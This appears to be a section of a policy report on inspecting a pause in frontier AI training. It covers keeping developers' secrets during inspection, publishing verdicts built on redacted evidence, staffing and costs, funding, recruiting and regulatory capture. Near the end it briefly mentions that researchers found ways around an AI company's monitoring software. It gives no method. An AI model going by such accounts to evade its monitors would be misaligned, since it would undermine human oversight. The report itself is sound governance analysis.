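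Both sides also have to trust the monitoring box. The developer will worry that it contains a hidden transmitter, and the inspectors will worry that the developer has rigged its green light. Baker and colleagues recommend vetting network taps and sensors extensively and limiting what they can do. For example, the developer could supply ten boxes of the same design, and the inspectors could pick five at random to take apart. If the developer had rigged two of the ten, the inspectors would pick at least one of them 78 percent of the time. This method fails if all ten share a flaw that nobody recognizes.

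If the developer supplies the equipment, espionage is harder because the inspectors bring nothing in, but cheating is easier. Inspectors should therefore supply their own seals and reference meters, which are simple enough for the developer to examine. The developer can supply network equipment that handles its most sensitive traffic.

The developer's security measures can interfere with the inspectors' instruments. Strong protection for weights calls for encrypting the traffic between machines, which prevents a network tap from showing what the traffic contains. At the Berkeley workshop described by nacicankaya, participants identified a possible conflict between monitoring encrypted traffic and meeting the requirements of RAND's highest security level, and discussed ways around it. They also considered it a key challenge to move confidential data into a secure checking facility without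 exposing it.

### Data that stays on the site

Under the IAEA's standard safeguards agreement, the agency must be willing to examine especially sensitive designs on the state's premises. The state need not send copies as long as the documents remain available for another look. Site A could similarly keep floor plans, scans and job records in a locked room, on a computer with no outside connection, and inspectors would take away only their conclusions.

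Some signals still have to leave the site. If the outgoing link from the checking equipment carried at most one kilobit a second, sending two terabytes of weights would take about 500 years, but sending a page of notes would take about half a minute. A slow link therefore protects the weights but not the methods. To protect the methods too, the link should accept only messages in a fixed format, such as a rack number and a pass or fail, and the developer should be able to read each one.

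If inspectors keep their records on the site, a developer that expels them also keeps their evidence, as Iran did with the IAEA's camera recordings. The inspectorate can avoid most of this problem by sorting records according to what they reveal. Pictures of a dark hall and logs from seals contain little worth stealing, so inspectors can send them off the site every hour. For job records, they need to send only the hashes. The developer could still destroy the job records after a lockout, but the inspectorate could use the hashes to detect any alteration.

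### Limiting what one inspector can take

The most effective protection is to give each inspector only the access her task requires. Apollo Research follows this principle by limiting sensitive information to as few people as practical. A resident who checks seals doesn't need a login to the developer's systems, and an evaluator who reads job records doesn't need to handle drives in a data hall. If no one has both kinds of access, a foreign government that wants both would have to recruit at least two people.

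METR (2026) described its precautions in February. It runs background checks on hires, divides information into six levels of confidentiality and gives every unreleased model an animal codename. Only the researchers evaluating a model can see its output. New staff practice answering awkward questions, because even confirming that METR does *not* have access to something can reveal which companies it is working with. The policy also warns about meeting titles on room displays and bets on prediction markets, and METR records slips and near misses. An inspectorate could adopt nearly all of these rules. The rules reduce the risk but don't eliminate it, since METR's incidents in March and May happened after it had published them.

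Inspectors can also leave their phones and laptops at the gate and borrow equipment inside. EconoTimes reported that Anthropic supplies the devices METR's team uses at the company. Borrowed devices make it harder to take files out, but a company that manages an inspector's laptop may be able to see what she opens. During a pause, it could learn which racks she planned to check. The inspectorate should own the devices instead and keep them on site at all times.

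A two-person rule makes it harder for a recruited inspector to plant a device or copy a file. It is worth having wherever someone could touch a running rack or read job records, ideally with pairs that change often. But if inspectors always worked in pairs, the same number of staff might check six racks a day instead of twelve, which would lower their chance of catching a 67-rack run within 30 days from about 95 percent to 79 percent. In an idle hall with working cameras, one inspector and the developer's escort should be enough.

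These measures address much of the developers' objection about weights, because inspectors can do their job without access to the weights. They do less to protect methods and layout, which a resident may learn by working in the building for a year. But a large site already has hundreds of technicians, contractors and guards, many of whom know the layout as well as any inspector would. A few carefully vetted residents would probably add only a little to the existing risk of leaks, unless they had privileges that the others lacked.

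### What US law adds

Under the federal Trade Secrets Act, an official who discloses a company's trade secrets without legal authority faces a fine, up to a year in prison, and dismissal. The act generally doesn't cover the private verifiers that some of the 2026 bills would use, so a pause statute should extend it to them. The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 covers anyone, including private inspectors, and sets a maximum of 15 years in prison for stealing trade secrets to benefit a foreign government. The threat of prison may deter a careless or greedy inspector, but it will matter much less to a foreign agent who expects to leave the country.

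A competitor might also request the inspectors' records under the Freedom of Information Act, but the act's fourth exemption covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that commercial information qualifies at least when its owner keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. The company does not need to prove that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm. Floor plans and job records should easily qualify.

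Congress can make the protection more explicit. The 1998 law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention in the United States exempts companies' confidential information from public records requests. It also allows companies to sue the federal government over wrongful acts by international inspectors. A similar clause would give AI developers a defendant able to pay damages, although damages could not recover a stolen model.

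*Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) governs what the government can do with secrets it has obtained lawfully. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency test data to get its pesticides approved, and it objected when the agency planned to disclose some of the data and use it in considering competitors' applications. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment. From 1972 to 1978, the law promised to keep the data secret if the company marked it as a trade secret, so breaking that promise could be a taking that required compensation. After 1978, the law told companies how the agency could use and disclose their data, so a company that still submitted data could not claim a taking.

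A pause statute should therefore specify from the start which facts the inspectorate will publish and which it will keep secret. The published facts might include the number of racks checked, the share of idle racks under seal, and any unexplained anomalies. A developer could still argue that *Monsanto* doesn't apply, because Monsanto received permission to sell pesticides in return for its data, whereas a developer under a compulsory pause receives nothing. A licensing system would weaken that argument.

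### What a verdict is worth when its evidence is secret

All these protections leave the public with less to examine, but how much less varied across METR's reviews in 2026. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report on its model Claude Opus 4.6 and could read five passages that the public version left out. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, no redaction affected the conclusions except where the text noted it. In November, when METR examined how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating, the company withheld from the public most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

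The November terms allowed METR to disclose that Anthropic had used its right to redact, and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. But METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgment in interpreting it as well as its honesty.

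A verdict can still be informative without its evidence, particularly when it contradicts the company. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models had been low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Outsiders could not have known how close the judgment was without access to the private version.

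Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for METR's unredacted report. White (2026) refused on the company's behalf in a letter of 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, saying that the material was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White acknowledged that withholding it makes METR's work hard for others to verify. In a reply the same day, Byrne (2026) asked for a confidential copy by 11 December and pointed out that the committee could read it in private, so the reasons against publishing it did not justify withholding it from the committee.

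Byrne has the better argument for a pause. A second group of readers adds some risk of a leak, but that risk need not be large. Five people could read the evidence in a locked room on the developer's premises and say whether they agree with the inspectors.

A rough calculation suggests that a credible second reading can reassure a competitor more than extra inspections. As calculated earlier, a clean report from inspections with a 95 percent chance of detecting a hidden run lowers the competitor's suspicion of cheating from 10 percent to about 0.6 percent, but only if it fully trusts the inspectors. If it thinks there is a 20 percent chance that they would give a clean report whatever they saw, its suspicion falls only to 2.6 percent. Raising the detection probability to 99 percent would lower that to 2.3 percent, while halving the competitor's distrust would lower it to 1.6 percent.

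Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Outsiders may have to trust that evaluators aren't lying, but they should be able to form their own view of the difficult judgments. Publication also lets outsiders tell good evaluators from overly friendly ones. Cotra, who helped write one of METR's investigations, accepts that redactions and limited staff time make full transparency impossible.

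A pause inspectorate could come closer to that standard than METR did in November, because most of its evidence concerns whether racks stayed off, which reveals little about how the developer trains its models. It can publish its sampling method, the number of checks, the detection probability and the computing it could not verify. Evidence about running racks is harder to publish and requires more judgment, so a second reading is most useful there. If the developer and the inspectorate disagree about a redaction, a neutral official should decide, since otherwise the developer would control how much the public learned about its compliance.

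The inspectorate can also publish a hash of its unredacted findings when it announces a verdict, then release the findings after an agreed period, perhaps two or three years, when most of the technical details will be out of date. Anyone could then check that nobody had altered them. Inspectors would have a reason to be careful because experts would eventually read their work, but a mistake might come to light only after the pause had ended.

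## Headcount and cost of inspection

Staff account for most of the cost of inspecting a pause. Instruments cost less, at least until inspectors can use the more advanced ones.

### How many people fill one post

A round-the-clock post needs someone on duty for 8,760 hours a year. A full-time job is 2,080 hours a year, which leaves each employee available for about 1,750 after 11 public holidays, four weeks of leave and two weeks of illness and training. Each post therefore needs five people.

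Five people per post is slightly optimistic. NRC's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026), which sets the fees nuclear plants pay, assumes only 1,481 hours of direct work per employee a year, because it also subtracts general administrative tasks. At that rate a post takes 5.9 people. Handovers also add to the number. If each of three daily shifts overlaps the next by half an hour, five people become 5.3. GAO's 1979 estimate for nuclear plants was also five or six. The calculations here use five, so a cautious planner should add almost a fifth.

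### A budget for the three sites

Suppose the inspectorate staffs all three sites around the clock. Site A has four posts: one at the gate, one at the instrument displays, and two for patrols, seal checks and repairs. Site B has two posts and Site C has one. At five people per post, the seven posts take 35 people. Analysts, technicians and supervisors add 40 percent, for a total of 49.

The staff would cost about $15 million to $25 million a year, assuming $300,000 to $500,000 per person including office space and management. The upper figure matches the NRC's cost of about $499,000 per direct employee, based on the $788.9 million of spending covered by its hourly rate and its 1,582 direct staff. Salaries and benefits account for only $228,000 of that, and the rest pays for support staff and the agency's overhead. The NRC is raising the rate from $318 to $337 an hour, mainly because it expects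 to spread those costs over 121 fewer direct staff. A new inspectorate with a few dozen employees could also have high overhead per person.

| Item | Assumption | First-year cost |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 49 people at $300,000 to $500,000 | $14.7 million to $24.5 million |
| Cameras | 300 at $10,000, installed | $3.0 million |
| Seals | 100 electronic at $2,000, 1,300 simple ones at $20 | $0.2 million |
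| Rack power meters | 1,300 at $2,000, installed | $2.6 million |
| Travel for visiting specialists | 300 trips at $2,500 | $0.8 million |
| Background checks | 49 at $6,000 | $0.3 million |
| Laboratory | Five specialists at $400,000, plus $1 million for equipment | $3.0 million |
| Total | | About $25 million to $34 million |

The unit prices in the table are round assumptions, not price quotes. Doubling the price of every camera and meter would add $5.6 million, so the total depends much more on the number of staff.

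The network taps and repeated samples described earlier could change that. Their designers want them to cost less than 10 percent as much as the hardware they monitor, and ideally less than 1 percent. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* puts the price of 16 Nvidia H100 accelerators at about $500,000 in 2025. At that price, the 72,000 accelerators still running at Site A would be worth $2.25 billion. Equipping them would cost less than $225 million if the designers met their target, and less than $22.5 million if they met their ideal. According to the draft treaty, better controls on the chips themselves should allow fewer inspections later, so some of this spending might eventually reduce the payroll.

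The inspection post at Site C, the smallest site, is poor value. It takes seven people, counting support staff, to watch 70 racks, at a cost of $30,000 to $50,000 per rack, compared with $1,200 to $2,000 at Site A.

### What cheaper plans give up

An office-hours plan with two residents at each site needs only six inspectors, or about eight people with support staff. If the residents together check twelve racks every working day, they have about an 89 percent chance of picking a rack from a 67-rack run within 30 days, compared with 95 percent for checks made seven days a week. Checking 17 racks each working day would raise the chance to about 95 percent.

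But a developer that trained only on nights and weekends would never be checked. The same six people could close most of this gap at little extra cost by working irregular hours. A round-the-clock post is therefore an expensive way to improve random sampling. Its main advantage is speed, since someone is already on site when an alarm goes off or a repair crew needs to break a seal.

The inspectorate could instead rely on instruments and random visits. Suppose eight inspectors visit all three sites on the same day, on average every five days, and check 80 racks in total. If they worked in pairs for six hours, each pair would have 18 minutes per rack. They would have a 95 percent chance of catching the 67-rack run if nobody warned the developer. Five more people would watch the instruments around the clock from the inspectorate's office. The plan would take 18 people, including support staff,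 and the 584 trips a year would cost about $1.5 million.

This plan is weakest between visits. If the developer restored power to all 12 idle halls, inspectors would have two and a half hours to freeze them, and a team that had to fly in would arrive too late. On running racks, the developer could stop a run while the inspectors waited at the gate, so the inspectors would depend on instruments that nobody has proved in a working data center.

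| Plan | Inspectors | With support staff | Staff cost a year | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven round-the-clock posts | 35 | 49 | $14.7 million to $24.5 million | Pays for permanent cover at sites that hardly need it |
| Two residents a site, office hours | 6 | 8 | $2.4 million to $4 million | No checks for three quarters of the week |
| Instruments and random visits | 13 | 18 | $5.4 million to $9 million | Slow response, and warning at the gate |
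| Two posts and two residents at Site A, visits to B and C | 16 | 22 | $6.6 million to $11 million | Slow response at B and C |

All four plans need the cameras, seals and meters. The last plan is probably the best for this developer. It keeps people on site where 90 percent of the racks are, with one post at the screens and another ready to respond, while the two residents work irregular hours. It costs less than half as much as the seven-post plan.

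### How this compares with nuclear inspection

The IAEA spends far less inspection time per site. In 2023, its inspectors spent more than 14,000 calendar days in the field at more than 1,300 facilities and other locations, according to Nuclear Engineering International, or about 11 days at each. The IAEA reports that the number of inspections and locations was about the same in 2024. Staffing seven posts around the clock for a year takes 7,665 eight-hour days, so the largest plan would use more than half as much inspection time on one AI developer as the IAEA uses worldwide.

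The IAEA's agreements also limit how much it may inspect. IAEA's *INFCIRC/153 (Corrected)*, the model for safeguards agreements under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, sets ceilings in inspector-days of up to eight hours, with 300 days to a "man-year":

- A reactor or a sealed store adds one sixth of a man-year, or 50 days, to the country's annual allowance.
- A plant that handles plutonium, or uranium enriched above 5 percent, may receive 30 × √E days, and the ceiling is never lower than 450. E is the larger of its inventory and its annual throughput, in "effective kilograms." For plutonium, that is simply the weight.
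- Any other facility may receive 100 + 0.4 × √E days.

A plant with 1,600 kilograms of plutonium could therefore receive 30 × 40 = 1,200 inspector-days a year, more than the 1,095 needed to staff one post around the clock. So the model agreement allows continuous inspection, but only at plants with a lot of the most sensitive material. Site A's idle halls are more like sealed stores, and the 50 inspector-days allowed for one of those would staff a round-the-clock post for less than three weeks.

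The agreement requires the IAEA to keep routine inspections to the minimum that works, and a state can ask for talks if it thinks inspectors are concentrating unduly on particular facilities. These rules protect operators from needless disruption. A pause agreement could cap inspections for the same reason, but it also needs a required minimum so that a budget shortfall or a regulator friendly to operators cannot reduce them to almost nothing.

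IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) provides €171.4 million a year for nuclear verification. The 2026 total is €223.7 million including work that is not yet funded. The regular budget comes to about €12,000 per day in the field. The seven-post plan would cost $3,200 to $4,500 per day, including instruments and a laboratory. Part of the difference is that resident inspectors live near their site, while IAEA inspectors travel the world.

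The rest may mean that 40 percent is too little for support staff. Carlson and Tilemann (2026) write that the IAEA has some 800 inspectors, but Bean and colleagues counted only about 250 in 2009, so the 800 may include everyone who works on safeguards. If so, and if the number of field inspectors has changed little, the agency has about two support staff for each inspector. At that ratio, 35 inspectors would need 70 support staff, and the total staff of 105 would cost $32 million to $53 million a year.

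The NRC is a closer comparison because its residents stay at one site. At $337 an hour and 1,481 hours a year each, two residents cost about $1 million a year. The licensee of each operating reactor also pays a flat annual fee of $5.554 million, which helps fund research, rulemaking and headquarters as well as oversight. The agency budgets $682.4 million for the country's 95 operating reactors, or $7.2 million each. Site A's share of the seven-post plan, 28 people, would cost $8.4 million to $14 million, more than the NRC budgets for all regulation of an average reactor.

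A resident inspector program can be useful with a small staff. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which independently oversees safety at American defense nuclear sites, has 14 resident inspectors, who published 249 weekly reports in fiscal 2025 (DNFSB, 2026).

### Continuous inspection at meat plants

The largest American program of this kind is meat inspection. Under federal law, a slaughterhouse that sells across state lines cannot operate without government inspectors, who examine the animals before slaughter and every carcass afterward. Plants that only process meat normally get at least one visit per shift, and one inspector may cover several plants a day. The Department of Agriculture's inspection service covers more than 6,000 plants on a budget of about $1.2 billion, or less than $200,000 per plant.

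Inspecting a slaughterhouse is cheaper than inspecting a pause would be, partly because the inspector can see what she is checking. It also helps that a slaughterhouse must by law stop production if it keeps inspectors out, so its owner wants them to turn up. A pause agreement could copy this by letting the developer run its racks for customers only while inspectors have full access and working instruments. The inspectorate would then need spare staff so that one inspector's illness doesn't interrupt a service that millions of people use.

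### Inspecting every large site

The number of frontier-size sites in the United States depends on the size cutoff and whether unfinished buildings count. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 and New Carlisle each exceed a gigawatt. The Anthropic contracts tied to specific sites total 5.9 to 9.6 gigawatts, equivalent to roughly five to nine sites like Site A. In March, OpenAI had more than six American sites under development besides the one at Abilene. As a rough estimate, a nationwide pause might cover 20 to 30 large sites once Google, Meta and others are included.

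With four posts at each site, the inspectorate would need 560 to 840 people, and staff would cost $170 million to $420 million a year. With two posts and two residents at each site, it would need 340 to 510 people, and staff would cost $100 million to $255 million a year.

Bullock (2026) reports in *Congress Should Do Something* that the Great American AI Act, the discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, would authorize $100 million a year for CAISI. That would just cover the smaller plan at 20 sites if each staff member cost $300,000, with nothing left for instruments, smaller sites or the center's other duties. Even the largest estimate for AI sites is less than half of the NRC's total 2026 budget of $971.5 million.

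### The larger cost of idle machines

Inspection costs little compared with the site itself. At the 2025 price of an H100, Site A's 504,000 accelerators would cost about $16 billion, and newer chips, the building and the power equipment would add to that. The highest first-year estimate for inspecting all three sites, $34 million, is about 0.2 percent of the $16 billion.

At full load, Site A uses about 9.9 million megawatt-hours of electricity a year, which costs about $590 million at an assumed $60 per megawatt-hour. Switching off 12 halls would cut the bill to about $85 million, saving nearly 15 times the cost of the inspections.

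Idle hardware costs far more than inspection. At the assumed rent of $5 an hour for each accelerator, a developer that leaves 6,000 racks unused loses about $52 million a day, or $19 billion a year. The real loss might be lower, since rents would fall if so many accelerators came onto the market at once. But the developer would bear this loss even if it paused without any inspectors, so it is a cost of the pause. Including it in the cost of verification makes inspection look hundreds of times more expensive than it is.

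Inspection also costs the developer some money beyond the inspectorate's budget. Escorts for four posts would take another 20 employees, or about $3 million a year at $150,000 each. Delays at the end of the pause could cost much more. Every hour that inspectors take to release the 6,000 racks costs about $2.2 million in rent, so one day's delay costs more than a year of inspection. The inspectorate should therefore hire extra staff for the restart and agree on the order of reopening well in advance, even if that raises its own budget.

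### Who should pay

Government funding makes inspectors financially independent of the company they inspect but exposes them to politics. The IAEA relies on contributions from its member states. In June 2026 it had enough money to operate only until mid-August, and more than half of its members had not paid that year's contributions, according to the EU's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026). Another EU statement put the unpaid contributions for 2025 at €124.2 million, nearly a third of the total. Carlson and Tilemann blame late payment by the wealthiest members, noting that the United States and China together account for 45 percent of the budget.

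Even when members pay in full, their contributions may not keep up with inflation. The G-77 (2026), a group of developing countries, objected that the draft budget for 2027 again left out an adjustment for inflation, which amounts to a cut of 3.8 percent a year. In October, *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies* (Stricker, 2026) described reports that the United States was restricting funding for two international agencies, although the State Department had said their work directly advances American security.

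By law, the NRC must recover nearly all of its budget, excluding certain activities, through fees on the companies it regulates. In 2026, that comes to $818.8 million of its $971.5 million budget. A plant cannot choose its inspectors or withhold payment because it dislikes their findings, but companies that pay for a regulator have a reason to lobby for a smaller one. The NRC also bills inspections by the hour, so a plant that draws more scrutiny pays more.

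The government pays for inspection at meat plants during regular hours, and the plants pay for overtime and holidays. That split would work badly in a pause because a developer charged for nights and weekends would have a reason to dispute those hours, which make up most of the week and are the best time for a hidden run.

The riskiest arrangement lets the company hire its own inspectors. Under an Illinois law, AI companies choose and pay their auditors. Bullock considers the law's auditing provisions well designed but thinks the state lacks the capacity to run a program this complex. He expects that without stronger oversight, auditors will compete to cause their customers the least trouble. In this "race to the bottom", little besides the threat of lawsuits would discourage companies from hiring auditors who approve everything. The 2026 White House pledge, under which six companies will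 hire external auditors, has the same weakness.

The Great American AI Act would try to correct this through federal rules on auditors' funding and conflicts of interest, and licenses the government could revoke. Bullock thinks such rules could produce an effective system if the Commerce Department ran it competently. The rules would help, but a regulator may not notice an auditor who simply doesn't look hard for problems. During a pause, it would be safer for the inspectorate to assign the inspectors and pay them from a common fund.

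Companies can finance that fund without much risk to its independence if the law sets a flat charge per accelerator. For the example developer, the highest first-year budget is $61 per accelerator, about the cost of renting one for 12 hours. The charge should not depend on the number of alarms or night shifts. The fund should hold at least several months' spending in reserve so that a late payment does not leave posts unstaffed.

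When a single developer pauses voluntarily, no law sets the inspection charge. The developer could deposit the full cost of inspection for the promised pause with a third party on the first day, and the inspectorate could draw on it without asking permission. The developer could still lock inspectors out after a dispute, but it could not quietly cut their budget.

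## Recruiting inspectors and keeping them independent

A fully funded inspectorate still has to recruit 49 people, and AI companies pay very high salaries for some of the skills it needs. Inspectors who work beside the developer's staff every day may also come to see the site as the developer does.

### Which jobs need AI expertise

The table is a rough estimate of how the 49 jobs divide by skill. The first two rows cover the 35 inspectors who fill the seven posts, and the other rows cover support staff.

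| Main skill | Work | People | Scarce AI expertise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data center operations | Gate, patrols and seal checks at Site A, one post at Site B, the post at Site C | 25 | No |
| Electrical and network engineering | Instrument displays at Site A, host records and network checks at Site B | 10 | No, but some training |
| Seals and surveillance | Calibration, repairs, camera review | 3 | No |
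| Distributed training | Job records, suspicious power traces, control tests | 5 | Yes |
| Investigation | Interviews, purchase records, front companies | 3 | No |
| Supervision | Shifts, reports, decisions on large freezes | 3 | Useful for one of them |

Only five people need experience training large models across many machines. These specialists judge whether a job log is plausible and what a strange power trace means, and they can do most of this from an office. Five is also enough to keep one on call at all hours. If the pause allowed small training runs or covered only some models, the specialists would have more borderline cases to judge, and the inspectorate might need ten of them.

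Most of the others could come from hospitals, shipyards, power plants or data centers. The NRC looks for similar general abilities in its residents, including attention to detail, listening and clear writing, along with knowledge of engineering or physical science. It has more trouble finding people with computer skills, and Brody reports in *NRC Inspector General Audits Agency's Cybersecurity; Identifies Staffing Issues* that it struggles to staff its cybersecurity inspections.

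### What the jobs pay elsewhere

Andersson Sundén and colleagues warn that inspectors at the IAEA and the OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior machine learning engineers at the frontier may earn $500,000 to $3 million. This pay gap applies to about a tenth of the jobs here, and the table gives approximate pay for the rest.

| Job | Approximate annual pay |
|---|---|
| US federal inspector, grades GS-12 and GS-13, in most of the country | $90,000 to $138,000 |
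| Technical staff at the UK AI Security Institute, 2025 | £65,000 to £145,000 |
| IAEA or OPCW inspector | $80,000 to $130,000, usually free of income tax |
| Electrician, US median, 2024 | $62,000 |
| Electrical engineer, US median, 2024 | $112,000 |
| Network architect, US median, 2024 | $130,000 |
| Senior engineer in frontier AI | $500,000 to $3 million |

Ordinary federal pay is competitive for staff who patrol and check seals. It is roughly competitive for electrical and network engineers, although the data center boom has probably raised those engineers' pay since 2024. It is far too low for the AI specialists. The main federal pay scale stops just below $200,000. Special pay authorities allow somewhat more. For example, a system that the Department of Homeland Security introduced for cybersecurity staff in 2021 allows salaries up to the vice president's, which was $255,800 at the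 time.

The estimated staff budget of $14.7 million to $24.5 million could cover much higher salaries. Paying the five specialists $1 million each and the other 44 people $300,000 each would total $18.2 million. A private inspectorate working under contract could pay these salaries, but a federal one would need Congress to raise the federal pay limit.

Some specialists will also accept lower pay. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, mentions an Anthropic employee who left to work at METR. An inspectorate could recruit five such people much more easily than 49.

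### Vacancies and turnover at the NRC

The NRC has trouble filling resident posts even without competition from AI companies. Turnover among its resident inspectors, excluding senior residents, rose from 21 percent in 2017 to 34 percent in 2023, according to NRC figures. But of the 21 who left their posts in 2023, 11 became senior residents and only three resigned. Promotion keeps good inspectors in the agency, but the sites they leave still get newcomers.

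In June 2025, during a hiring freeze, the NRC was advertising for senior resident inspectors at seven sites. Seven resident offices were less than 90 percent staffed that year, which was an improvement (Aird, 2026, *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activities in Calendar Year 2025*).

Location is a large part of the problem. *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042* (2025) blamed the rule that made residents move at least every seven years. NRC's *Benchmarking*, a comparison with other agencies that keep staff on site, found that several residents at one such agency, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, had quit after their tours, usually because they didn't want to move back to Washington. Large data centers are often far from big cities too.

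Hiring is also slow. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s Recruiting and Retention Activities* (2024) found that the agency took an average of 148 days to fill a job in fiscal 2023. The federal target was 80 days, and the average elsewhere in government was 101. The agency hired 281 people that year; its goal was 400. If hiring inspectors took as long, a year-long pause would be two fifths over before the first one arrived. A government that might order a pause should recruit and vet a reserve of inspectors in advance.

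### What other agencies have tried

Extra pay helps, but the sums agencies usually offer have not ended shortages. NRC resident inspectors get a special salary schedule and retention and relocation incentives. Some Department of Energy sites pay whole groups of staff a 10 percent retention incentive, but the department still had to hire contractors to complete the work. Nobody has measured how many more vacancies there would be without these payments.

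In September 2025 the NRC tried to make it easier to become a resident inspector and to move on afterward. The commission opened resident jobs to more physical scientists and told staff to count relevant experience "regardless of when it was gained" (Safford 2025, *Staff Requirements*). Residents who finish a tour can normally work from home full time for up to three years, so they don't have to move again right away. The commission asked for a later assessment of whether the changes work.

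Accepting experience from earlier in a career would also make it easier to recruit retired data center staff. They know where a site keeps its spare cables and which explanations for a power spike make sense, and they may welcome a one-year job. They should not inspect a former employer. Retired NRC resident inspectors could teach them how to keep a reliable log and question an operator without giving orders.

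Contractors are most useful for short peaks, such as the first count and the restart. An older NRC paper treats them as a fallback if industry competes for the same recruits. Having contractors decide whether the use of a running rack broke the rules is riskier, because a firm that evaluates AI for paying clients may hope to win the developer's business later.

Secondment, or borrowing staff from another employer, could supply the AI specialists quickly. US law lets universities and many nonprofit organizations lend people to federal agencies for two years, extendable to four, and keep paying their salaries. But the lender may have its own interests, as UNSCOM's dependence on governments showed in Iraq. An employee on leave from an AI company would be a worse choice than one from a university, because she would expect to return to the company or join one of its rivals.

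Broader inspection jobs take longer to learn. In 1980 new NRC inspectors needed 18 to 24 months of training. Patrol inspectors at a data center would have a much narrower task and could probably learn it in several weeks, followed by supervised shifts. They would need regular retraining because the hardware changes quickly. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s (NRC) Cybersecurity Inspection Program* found that the NRC had not clearly defined how some of its specialists should keep up their qualifications. In March 2026 the commission ordered refresher training for all regional inspectors.

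AI tools can sort job records and camera images, which would let a few specialists cover more racks. The evidence for relying on these tools alone is poor, since METR and Redwood Research found ways around OpenAI's monitoring software. The strongest models also belong to companies that may be under inspection. The inspectorate should run its tools on its own computers, using a model whose weights it holds, and plant discrepancies in the records to measure how many the tools miss.

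### How a resident comes to share the operator's view

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator starts to serve the industry it oversees, and it can happen without bribery. A resident at Site A depends on the same few technicians to explain every odd reading, and most of their explanations are true. After 200 alarms with innocent explanations, she expects the next one to have one too, and may close it without checking. She also sees how hard the technicians work, so she may be reluctant to disrupt their week with a freeze order.

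Capture can begin quickly. In 2009 David Beim, a Columbia University professor, examined the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's supervision of large banks and found a culture of deference to them. One employee told him that capture had set in within three weeks on the job. Even a large team of examiners can also depend too much on what the bank chooses to report. In 2012 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan Chase, yet it was slow to grasp the risk in a London trading portfolio that lost more than $6 billion. A Senate investigation later found that the bank had withheld information from the agency.

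The NRC checks inspectors' behavior for signs of capture. Its *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities* defines objectivity as freedom from "both partiality and antagonism" toward a plant and its staff. Managers observe each inspector on site once a year where practicable, assess whether she verifies what the plant tells her, and record their judgment in her annual review. Guarding against antagonism makes sense for a pause as well, because an inspector who treats every burst hose as a sign of cheating will fill the log with alarms that nobody can resolve.

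A pause inspectorate could also run blind tests of its resident inspectors. A visiting specialist might swap a seal for one with the wrong number, or alter a serial number in the inventory, without telling the residents or the developer's site staff. If the residents caught 18 of 20 planted errors in the first three months and 12 of 20 in the next three, their supervisor should suspect that they were becoming complacent or too trusting.

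### Tour limits and the expertise they cost

The NRC has raised the limit on a resident's stay at one plant from three years to five in 1981, seven in 1997 and ten in September 2025. It made the latest extension in response to vacancies, and its staff concluded that other safeguards would reveal any loss of objectivity. The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025) had found that the agency's guidance on tour lengths was inconsistent, which could create the appearance of a conflict of interest.

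Frequent moves waste inspectors' expertise. GAO's 1983 report *NRC Needs Alternative To Mandatory Relocation* found that resident inspectors generally took one to two years to get to know a plant well. Some said that after a couple of years they began to see patterns in small defects they had noticed early on, and these led them to deeper problems. Forced moves may also make people resign. When the NRC began sending regional inspectors to live near plants, its annual loss of reactor inspectors rose from 3.5 to 17 percent.

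The last column of the table shows how much of a full tour an inspector would spend learning if learning took one to two years.

| Rule | Where it applies | What happens afterward | Share of time spent learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| About five years at one bank | OCC lead examiners at large banks | The examiner moves to another bank or job | 20 to 40 percent |
| Seven years in the organization | OPCW inspectors | The inspector leaves, taking her expertise | 14 to 29 percent |
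| Ten years at one plant, with exceptions | NRC residents | The inspector moves within the agency | 10 to 20 percent |
| No limit | Department of Energy site representatives | Most stay for their whole career | Under 10 percent |

The OPCW's rule is especially disruptive because it removes people from the organization entirely. With about 100 inspectors, a seven-year limit means replacing at least 14 a year. Andersson Sundén and colleagues say the limit already causes a brain drain and warn that an AI inspectorate should learn from it.

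None of the other agencies in the NRC's comparison worried about their on-site staff losing objectivity. That is weak evidence that long tours are safe, because an agency that isn't looking for lost objectivity is unlikely to find it. Canada provides somewhat better evidence. By 1983 it had kept two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant for about 20 years without requiring them to move, and its regulator had identified no potential case of lost objectivity.

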